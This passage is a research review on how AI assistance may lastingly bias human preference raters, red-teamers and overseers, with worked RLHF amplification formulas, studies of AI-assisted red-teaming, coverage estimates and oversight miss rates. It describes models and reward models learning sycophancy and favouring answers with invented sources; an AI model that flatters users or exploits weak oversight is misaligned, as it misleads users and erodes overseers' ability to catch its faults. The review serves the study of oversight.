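p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f × δ

In the example, p₀ is 0.50 and δ is 0.25. If 40% of the labels come from affected raters, p rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0 to ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. The reward model then gives a slightly higher reward to the answer with the invented source.

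Both f and δ are guesses. In the diagnosis experiments, which used a different task, the error rate on critical samples was 13 to 26 points higher among people who had just stopped using the AI, so a δ of 0.25 is near the top of the measured range. Because f is a share of labels, a few prolific raters can make it large. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's early RLHF work selected the most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement with others.

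### From rewards to the model's answers

How far a biased reward moves the language model depends on the penalty for straying from its starting version. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If the penalty has strength λ, the ideal result of training is

new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ λ) ÷ Z

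Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two answers. A change of Δr in the reward difference therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by

e^(Δr ÷ λ)

With a λ of 0.2, the 0.41 in the example (0.405 before rounding) multiplies the odds of the answer with the invented source over the other answer by about 7.6. A model that would otherwise have given the two answers equally often now gives the one with the invented source 88% of the time.

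Affected raters changed the odds in the labels from 1 to 1.5, and training raised that 1.5 to the power of 1 ÷ λ, here the fifth power. With a λ of 1, the model's odds would change exactly as much as the labels' odds. With a smaller λ, training exaggerates the change:

| Share of labels affected (δ = 0.25) | Raters choosing the invented source | Change in reward difference | Odds multiplied by, λ = 1 | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.2 |
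|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.3% | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 75% | 1.10 | 3 | 243 |

Real training would not follow these figures exactly, because they assume that the reward model fits this pair of answers perfectly and that training reaches its ideal end point. A reward model also has to rely on some feature that the favoured answers share. If it can't look up sources, it might learn to reward citations in general, which would spread the error to answers whose sources are real but irrelevant.

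The harm also depends on how evenly unaffected raters would split between the two answers. If only 5% of them chose the one with the invented source, a rise to 15% would multiply the model's odds of giving that answer by more than 400. But a model that started with even odds would give it less than once in 5,000 times, because the reward would still strongly favour the accurate answer.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that errors on close calls also do the most damage in practice. Wu trained reward models on a public set of preference labels after flipping 30% of them. One reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs when the flipped labels were for the closest calls, compared with 23% when they were for the clearest cases.

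### Why more labels do not remove the error

With 100 independent labels on the example pair, the measured share would typically be within about 5 points of 60%, and with 10,000 labels it would be within about half a point. Collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise without moving it toward the 50% that unaffected raters would have given.

Agreement between raters may even improve. If two raters choose independently, and each picks the invented source with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²:

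| Labels affected | Raters choosing the accurate answer | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 52% |
| All | 25% | 62.5% |

This happens only when unaffected raters are closely divided. If only 10% of them chose the invented source, a rise to 20% would lower agreement from 82% to 68%, which might alert the developer.

Checking the reward model against labels it hasn't seen can mislead in the same way. If those labels come from the same raters, the best possible accuracy on the example pair rises from 50% to 60% once the model has learned their error. Such checks are also insensitive to random errors. In Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But random swaps go in both directions, so they weaken the reward signal without tilting it towards one kind of answer.

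Asking raters to justify their choices might not help much. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 raters sometimes saw an answer they had rejected presented as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these switches, and some praised the content of the answer they had rejected.

Shared errors also reduce how much information each additional rater provides, as repeated answers from one medical student did in the tissue-sample task. The same correction applies. The effective sample size is the total number of raters divided by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the number of raters in a group, such as those with the same employer or assistant, and ρ is the correlation between two of their labels. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each, with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about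 as much information as 48 independent ones. Doubling every group to 400, for 2,000 raters in total, would raise that only to about 49.

This correlation is a separate problem from the average shift, f × δ, which does not depend on ρ. Correlation makes the estimate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example with ten AI judges and 100 pairs of answers. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant result (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

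Nobody has measured ρ among raters who produce RLHF labels. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect of clustering in data from Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. But it grouped the judgments by prompt, and prompts rarely repeat in that data, so the result is weak evidence about raters who share an employer or an assistant.

### When training amplifies a bias

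The worked example follows two answers, but a language model can give many answers to one prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed all of them together in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main result applies to any property of an answer, such as whether it cites an invented source.

They proved that training makes a property more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, having the property goes with a higher value of e^(reward ÷ λ). If a share q of those answers has the property and training is light, this reduces to

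change in share ≈ q × (1 − q) × (average reward with the property − average reward without it) ÷ λ

The term q × (1 − q) is close to zero when the starting model almost never, or almost always, does the thing in question. For the worked example, suppose every answer with an invented source has the same 0.41 advantage in reward. The exact formula then gives:

| Answers with invented sources before training | After training |
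|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A rater's bias is therefore most dangerous where the model does not yet strongly favor one answer. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that training can hardly amplify sycophancy if the starting model assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes.

The reward gap comes from labels that compare an answer that has the property with one that lacks it. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias as the average log-odds over these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, a positive average means the reward model will favour the property.

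Raters can favour the property in most comparisons without making this average positive. If 60% of raters choose the answer with the invented source in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do so in the tenth, where the invention is blatant, the average log-odds is about −0.09. Raters can therefore offset many mild errors by catching a few blatant cases. This protection may fail under heavy training, where a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

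Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

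So the same procedure amplified the error on some prompts and corrected it on the rest, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment started from finished reward models and did not trace their preferences back to particular raters.

Other biases also seem to grow between the human labels and the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF strongly amplified a slight preference in the data for longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as flattery and padding correlated positively with reward models' preferences (0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

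### When the assistant and the trained model share errors

The assistant a developer gives raters to check answers may be closely related to the model being trained, and so may miss the same errors. Suppose the model invents sources in 10% of its answers. An unrelated assistant that misses 10% of those cases would wrongly approve 1% of all answers. A related assistant might miss 60% of them and wrongly approve 6%. Raters would then see six times as many approved answers with invented sources, and have more opportunity to learn to accept them.

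These figures are invented, but models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

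In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), all nine AI judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

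Shared errors are harmful in RLHF because the model being trained already makes them fairly often, which gives a biased reward the most to amplify. They probably also make human labels less useful. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models differed more. By analogy, a model would learn less from raters who have adopted an assistant's view that it already shares, though the experiment used only AI labels.

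Replacing the checker with an unrelated one would stop exposing raters to the old checker's errors, but it wouldn't immediately change raters who had already adopted them. If the newly trained model then became the next assistant, the bias could grow or die out, as in the feedback loop between people and the face network.

### What weakens the chain

The share of affected labels may be small. If f is 5%, the odds in the example rise by a factor of only 1.3. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they use them to answer open-ended questions. Neither figure concerns preference labels, and only some people who use an assistant would adopt its errors.

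The shift in each affected rater may also be small. In the emissions annotation experiment, Beck and colleagues found no sign that people formed a strong, lasting impression of the AI's accuracy at the start of the task. This is weak evidence of a small shift, because people can learn an AI's errors without forming any opinion of its accuracy.

Giving raters different assistants would help if the assistants made different mistakes. If only one assistant in four misses invented sources, the affected share falls from 40% to 10%, and the factor of 7.6 falls to 1.6. But assistants share too many mistakes for this to work fully. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. By the design-effect formula, their verdicts were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation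 could not have raised that above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different families. Kohli found hardly any benefit, while *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People seem to be more independent than models, since Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but they might become less so if they use the same assistants.

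Other training signals can also limit the damage. Rewards for passing software tests or getting a mathematical answer right don't depend on raters' preferences. Developers can also score answers against a written rubric, which lets them see how much each behaviour contributes to the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) argues that a reward model of this kind has less capacity to learn biases that the rubric doesn't describe. But describing a bias in the rubric doesn't necessarily remove it. In the paper, such a model still rewarded sycophancy after it was fitted to an AI's preferences, which followed a written constitution that discourages sycophancy.

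Developers can also correct the reward directly. For a known bias, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making it more common. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.41 for every answer with an invented source. Applying it would require a reliable detector of invented sources, and if one existed, the raters could have used it too.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to make the reward model account for raters' biases. When three-quarters of the responses were biased, its method was right 67.6% of the time on one set of questions and 49.2% on another, compared with about 2% and 10% for ordinary fitting. The test used standard cognitive biases, so the method may not detect an error that raters have learned from an assistant.

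Replacing human labels with AI feedback removes the human rater, but the AI's bias then enters every label. Asking the same model repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes combining many cheap AI labels with a smaller set of human labels, using the human labels to estimate and correct the AI's bias. The correction is only as accurate as the human labels. Suppose an AI chooses the answer with the invented source 75% of the time. If unaffected raters choose it 50% of the time, the estimated bias is 25 percentage points. If 40% of the human labels come from affected raters, and this raises the overall human rate to 60%, the estimate falls to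 15 points. The other 10 points would stay in the training data, treated as a human preference.

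## Red-teamers and overseers who use models to judge models

When a red-teamer doesn't think of a prompt, the omission leaves no record, unlike a rater's wrong label. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so a red-teamer's judgment lies mostly in choosing where to look. An assistant could harm that judgment by narrowing the search, even if it never gives a wrong verdict. Overseers instead review outputs that are sent to them. Nearly all of these are sound, and the overseer has to notice the few that aren't.

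No published experiment seems to have tested red-teamers or overseers for lasting effects. A few studies have looked at red-teamers while they had AI help, and the rest of the evidence comes from research on creativity, visual search and aviation.

### Whether ideas stay narrow after the help ends

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 460 people had two minutes to list unusual uses for each of three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. One group saw seven uses that GPT-4o had suggested for each object, another saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, and a third worked alone. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

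All three groups listed about the same number of ideas in this last round. But the people who had seen strategies came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who had always worked alone (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more similar to one another (p = 0.017). Ideas from different people in the strategies group were also more alike. The people who had seen ready-made uses did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

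The two AI groups didn't differ significantly from each other either, so it's too early to conclude that strategies are worse than ready-made ideas. If they are, one possible reason is that people can apply the same strategy to a tyre and a shoe, but a use for a tyre doesn't help them with a shoe. Similarly, a red-teamer can try an attack strategy, such as posing as a doctor, on almost anything, but a suggested prompt about one product is hard to reuse.

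In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks in the laboratory for a week, and about half of them used ChatGPT on the middle five days. The ChatGPT users did better on those days, but their advantage had mostly gone on the seventh day, when everyone worked without AI. About a month later, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without AI. The former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 for the other group (1 means identical in meaning). On the first day, before anyone had used ChatGPT, the figures were 0.35 and 0.36.

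This is the longest follow-up of narrowed ideas, but it is small, with only 61 people. Similarity was measured between pairs of ideas, and each idea belongs to many pairs, so the measurements are not independent and the reported p-value (0.001 or less) may overstate how certain the result is. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the former ChatGPT users had more novel ideas at the follow-up.

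De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found that people's work becomes slightly more alike when they use AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The analysis also suggests that the effect may persist after people stop using AI. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, this last finding is based on only a few studies, and the researchers call it preliminary.

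The effect was stronger when people had to solve a specific problem than when they could answer freely. A red-teamer trying to make a particular chatbot give dangerous medical advice has a specific problem to solve, so studies that use open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a sponge, may understate the effect on red-teamers. But none of these studies involved red-teaming.

Psychologists study a similar problem called design fixation, in which people who have seen an example keep reproducing its features. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people who saw AI-generated images while developing ideas showed more fixation than people who used ordinary sources of inspiration or none. Some shifted their fixation from the original example to the AI's images. Red-teamers who use AI suggestions to move beyond familiar attacks might likewise become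 fixated on the attacks the AI tends to suggest. The study measured fixation only while people were developing ideas, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

### Red-teamers with AI suggestions

Red-teamers can search narrowly even without AI. *STAR* (2024), a paper on how to organise red-teaming, warns that people given open-ended instructions may focus on familiar or easy weaknesses and leave others untested. An AI assistant could therefore widen the search, as it did in the most relevant study.

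In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. Most had never red-teamed before. The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafted reports. The students could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

With the AI, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, an increase of about a third. The median number of students who tried each kind of attack more than doubled, from 10 to 21.5. The students must have spread their efforts more evenly, because the median would not have risen so much if the AI had steered everyone to a few favourites. Even without the AI, the students as a group tried every kind of attack at least once.

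These kinds of attack are broad, however, so two prompts of the same kind can be nearly identical. When students had the AI's help, it wrote 57% of the prompts they sent, and 33 of the 71 students sent only AI-written prompts. Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might otherwise have missed. Six said the suggestions anchored them, including one whose own prompts came to follow "a similar style".

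Some evidence suggests that students learned from the suggestions. When they had the AI but wrote their own prompts, 12.9% of these prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when they had no AI. But the students judged success themselves, and when they had the AI, they saw its assessment first. They may have become better at attacking or quicker to call an attack successful.

The study could also provide a rough test for lasting effects. Half of the students used the AI first and then worked without it, while the others worked without it first. Comparing their unaided sessions would show whether the first group's prompts were more varied or more alike, although that group also had 12 more minutes of practice. Park and colleagues combine the two orders in their main results and leave to future research whether repeated exposure makes people's searches more alike.

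Experienced red-teamers also report benefits. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 people from industry described a character, such as a frustrated product designer, and an AI rewrote their attack prompts from that character's point of view. Several said the AI's suggestions got them out of repetitive patterns. After two rounds, one began using parts of the suggestions in their own strategies, which could be useful learning or the beginning of a habit. Everyone worked alone first and then with the AI, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of practice.

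The benefit may not last if the suggestions become repetitive. In *Vipera* (2025), a study of people checking image generators for problems, five participants thought the AI's suggestions might converge after a while, though the study did not measure this.

A narrower range of attack ideas would do the most harm where people contribute something that automated attacks lack. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at security challenges on a public platform. Automated attacks succeeded more often overall, especially on tasks that called for systematic exploration, but manual attempts sometimes did better on tasks that needed creative reasoning. If red-teamers come to think of the same attacks as the AI, their manual work will add less to what automation already covers.

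The instructions for a red-teaming exercise can change what it finds, at least when a model carries out the attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers, and ran 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The researchers argue that organisers should publish their instructions because these limit which harms an exercise can reveal. An AI assistant's suggestions might similarly limit what people find, but they change from one session to the next and are harder to publish.

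AI help can also affect how red-teamers judge what they find. In the shopping study, the AI flagged a failure in 89% of replies, and the students chose the same failure category as the AI in 96% of those cases. The students submitted 150 of the AI's 160 draft reports unchanged. But they didn't accept everything, and counted only 51 of 310 attacks as successful. The assistants and the shopping chatbot all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared some blind spots.

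### How shared suggestions distort estimates of coverage

After an exercise, a developer wants to know how many failures the red-teamers missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of animals in a forest. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed.

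For two people who test the same model separately, the estimate is

total failures ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures each person found and m is the number that both found. Suppose a model has 100 failures, of which one tester finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The first tester found 12 of the second tester's 30, or 40%. If 40 failures are 40% of the total, the total is 100, which is correct.

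The calculation works only if the testers find failures independently. If both follow suggestions from the same assistant, they might have 24 failures in common instead of 12. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, half the true number. The testers might also keep some of the assistant's habits after they stop using it. For this third case, the table uses an overlap of 18, an invented figure halfway between the other two.

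| How the testers work | Found by both | Different failures found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Unaided, with shared habits | 18 | 52 | 67 | 15 | 48 |
| With shared suggestions | 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 54 |

Here, shared suggestions reduce the number of different failures the testers find from 58 to 46, and they make the search look almost complete when more than half of the failures remain. Each tester's total is the same in every row, so checking individual productivity would not reveal either problem. If the habits last, repeating the exercise without the assistant won't fully correct the estimate.

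Testers who never use AI can have the same problem, because some failures are easier to find than others and both testers will tend to find the easy ones. An assistant can also cause the opposite error by giving each tester different suggestions. If that reduced the overlap to 6, the estimate would be 200. A developer who never uses the formula may still reason similarly, concluding that testing is nearly finished because new testers keep reporting known failures.

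No study has measured how much an assistant changes the overlap between red-teamers' findings. The shopping study shows that more students tried each kind of attack when they had the AI, but it doesn't show whether they found the same failures.

### Rare failures in long streams of good work

Some red-teamers are becoming overseers. One industry practitioner told Park and colleagues, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to test safety reliably before release, which may leave more failures for people to catch in systems already in use.

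An overseer of a good system rarely sees a bad output, and rarity alone gives people a reason to flag fewer. The formula for the best threshold, β*, depends on how common faults are. In signal detection theory, it corresponds to a criterion of

c = ln β* ÷ d'

For an overseer with a d' of 2 who treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, the result is:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | β* | c | Faults missed | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
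|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

This overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones equally well in all three rows, and makes the fewest possible mistakes in each. But when one output in 100 is faulty, making the fewest mistakes means missing 90% of the faults. In most oversight, a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, so the overseer should flag outputs more readily.

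People seem to become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, even when their job is to find them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that much of this effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some of the misses were hasty key presses. Overseers may therefore do better if they can reopen cases.

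Time on the job also matters. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth ran experiments, prompted by the work of wartime radar operators, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Reading a model's answers is more varied than watching a clock hand, and none of this research involved people overseeing AI.

An assistant that catches most faults makes them rarer among the outputs it passes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the assistant catches 45 of them without raising any false alarms. Of the 955 outputs it passes, 5 are faulty, or about one in 190, compared with one in 20 before. The overseer has to find these rarer faults while seeing the assistant's approval beside each output.

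It is hard to predict how this would affect the overseer's own judgment over time, and nobody has tested it with overseers. In the tissue-sample experiments, one in six of the AI's labels was wrong, always on the same kind of sample, so people had many chances to learn the error. An overseer who sees one wrong approval in 190 has far fewer. But because the other 189 approvals were right, the overseer may learn to assume that whatever the assistant passes is fine. Rare errors could therefore make overseers less likely to inherit a specific bias but more likely to become reluctant to flag anything.

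### When the person and the assistant miss the same outputs

If the assistant and the person both check every output, a bad one gets through only when both miss it:

joint miss rate = share of bad outputs the assistant misses × share of those that the person also misses

Suppose the assistant misses 10% of bad outputs. If the person independently misses 30%, 3% get through both checks (0.10 × 0.30). If the person instead misses 80% of the outputs that the assistant missed, 8% get through, nearly three times as many. The assistant still misses 10%, and the person may be as good as ever at catching everything else.

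The 80% figure is only an example, but aviation research shows that the difference can be large. Skitka's students were more than ten times as likely to miss an event if they had an aid that failed to announce it, though the aid was still running at the time.

The evidence suggests that people add most when they know things the AI doesn't. In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when the conversation went beyond a single turn. They suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This is a sensible strategy, but it isn't much of a check on the model, and its advantage will shrink as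 models learn more of what people know.

The effect of switching the assistant off depends on whether the overseer's errors last. If an overseer passes bad outputs only because the assistant's approval is on the screen, removing it should bring the miss rate on those outputs back to 30%. If the overseer has inherited the assistant's bias, the rate stays high. Loss of skill is a separate problem, as the research on clinicians showed, and would mainly affect detection of the faults the assistant used to catch. The table compares three overseers, assuming they stop everything the assistant flags. Its last row adds an invented loss of skill.

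| Overseer | Misses among faults the assistant catches | Misses among faults it doesn't | All misses, assistant on | All misses, assistant off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 30% | 3% | 30% |
| With inherited bias | 30% | 80% | 8% | 35% |
| With inherited bias and lost skill | 40% | 80% | 8% | 44% |

The overseer with inherited bias would be a poor fallback for rechecking outputs that the assistant had approved, even though 35% is not much worse than 30% overall. An organisation may well need that recheck, because it may have switched the assistant off after discovering a kind of fault that the assistant misses. If the approved outputs contain 100 bad ones, an independent overseer would find about 70, while the overseer with inherited bias would find about 20.

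Lost skill would matter when the overseer has to catch all kinds of fault alone, such as during an outage. In the table, it makes no difference while the assistant is on, because the assistant catches the faults that the person would now miss. An organisation could therefore record steady results for months while its overseers became worse at working without the assistant. These calculations show what a lasting shift would do if one occurred. The claim that it occurs in overseers of AI systems is still an inference from experiments on other people and tasks.

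### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system if necessary. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

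The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

Awareness is a modest demand, and it didn't reliably protect people in the tissue-sample and flight experiments. Skitka's advance explanation didn't reduce omission errors, which are the main danger for overseers of a good system. Article 14 also mentions neither effects on people's judgment after they stop using a system nor the use of a second AI to help them check the first.

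The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But if working with the same system has led each of them to accept 80% of the false matches it typically produces, both will confirm at least 60% of those, even if they never confer.

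## Ways to prevent a lasting shift, and how to test for one

The easiest precaution is to tell evaluators that their assistant makes mistakes, which is roughly what Article 14 requires. Other precautions change how people work with the assistant or keep some people from using it. Most of the evidence for these precautions concerns mistakes people make while they can see the assistant's advice, so a team that wants to know whether its raters' own judgment has shifted will have to test the raters.

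### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue-sample task. Participants classified 60 samples with a simulated AI that always mislabelled one kind of sample, then 25 samples alone. In Experiment 1, 175 students read an introduction to the AI that said either that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. In Experiment 2, half of the 198 online participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, while the other half read only that AI systems can reduce human error. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

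The error rates on the kind of sample that the AI mislabelled were:

| | First 60 samples (AI on) | Last 25 samples (alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, warning | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
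| Experiment 3, never had the AI | 4% (alone) | 6% |

(The ranges in Experiment 2 cover two versions of the task. In one, the AI's mistake was to call healthy samples positive, and in the other it was to call diseased samples negative.)

Warned participants made fewer unaided errors than unwarned ones in all three experiments, but each experiment's evidence is weak. The difference was not statistically significant in Experiments 1 and 3, and the significant result in Experiment 2 combined answers given with and without the AI. A rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations of all three experiments, counting only the "20% wrong" message from Experiment 1, is that warnings reduced unaided errors by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 17). In this task, a warning probably removes about half of the errors people would otherwise make alone.

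Vicente and Matute infer from Experiment 3 that the warning reduced the inherited bias, because warned people did not differ significantly from people who never had the AI, whereas unwarned people did. But the warned group's 15% is exactly halfway between the other two groups' figures, and it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24% either. The analysis corrected for a large number of comparisons, which makes any single difference hard to detect. Without that correction, the p-value for warned people against people who never had the AI would be about 0.04, so some of the bias probably remained.

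The warnings had less effect on ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 1, students who had read "20% wrong" later classified 45% of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 54% for students who had read no figure. In Experiment 2, the percentages were 59% with the warning and 66% without. Both differences are consistent with some protection but could be due to chance. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI leaned towards its bias on these samples more than people who had never used it.

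How a warning works is also unclear. In Experiment 3, warned people followed the AI's wrong labels almost as often as unwarned people did, so the warning can't have helped mainly by making them reject bad advice. Perhaps they followed the labels but were less likely to treat them as a guide to what counts as a positive sample. Knowing how often the AI fails doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from copying its mistakes. In Experiment 1, the students who had read no figure for the AI's error rate later estimated it at 22%, closer to the true 16.7% than either other group's estimate, yet they copied its mistake most often.

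A warning is easy to write, but it may make people distrust good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and others in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Distrust did no harm in the tissue-sample task, because people working alone were nearly perfect at it. Raters who are less accurate than their assistant would lose more by ignoring it. Warnings also failed to prevent the shifts in opinion among people who wrote with a biased assistant, so warnings may not help with questions that have no right answer.

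None of these warnings specified which kind of sample the AI got wrong. A team that knows its reference checker misses invented sources could warn raters about that. Such a warning should be more useful than a general one, but it can cover only errors that someone has already found.

### Feedback on each case

Feedback after each case would show raters when the assistant is wrong. The 2026 experiment by Cabitza and Vicente comes closest to testing this. Of its 289 medical students, 221 had an AI's help in the first phase. The students later worked alone on cases that included 30 with a hidden diagnostic rule.

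Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report these results for the three groups that had the AI:

| Help in the first phase | Students | Hidden-rule cases right, alone | Other cases right, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 70 | 48.0% | 78.3% |
| Advice and confidence | 94 | 46.2% | 80.1% |
| Advice and feedback | 57 | 55.8% | 74.2% |

The feedback group scored 7.8 points higher on the hidden-rule cases than the advice group (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points higher than the group that saw the AI's confidence (3.1 to 16.1). Cabitza and Vicente assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is probably close enough to random.

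The right answer to every hidden-rule case was "positive", so a slightly greater readiness to say "positive" could explain the lead. A criterion shift of only about 0.2 standard deviations would produce the difference between 48.0% and 55.8%, since z(0.558) − z(0.480) ≈ 0.2.

The same shift would make students worse at cases where the right answer is "negative". Suppose that four in five of the other cases were negative, and that students without feedback got 78.3% of both kinds right. A shift of 0.2 would raise their accuracy on positive cases to about 84% and lower it on negative cases to about 72%, for an average of about 74%, which is what the feedback group scored. The real mix of cases may have been different, but the example shows that a change in criterion alone could produce both results.

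An experiment could settle the question by adding negative cases that look like the hidden-rule cases but lack the hidden feature. Students who had discovered the rule would tell the two apart, while students who had only become more inclined to say "positive" would mislabel more of the new cases.

This experiment measured people's judgment after the AI was gone, but only to see what they had learned about a rule. It didn't test whether feedback stops people from copying an AI's systematic error. Feedback is also hard to provide, because someone has to know the right answer. A team could still give it on a small share of items, for instance by planting invented sources in some answers and telling raters afterwards whether they had caught them.

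### Judging before seeing the advice

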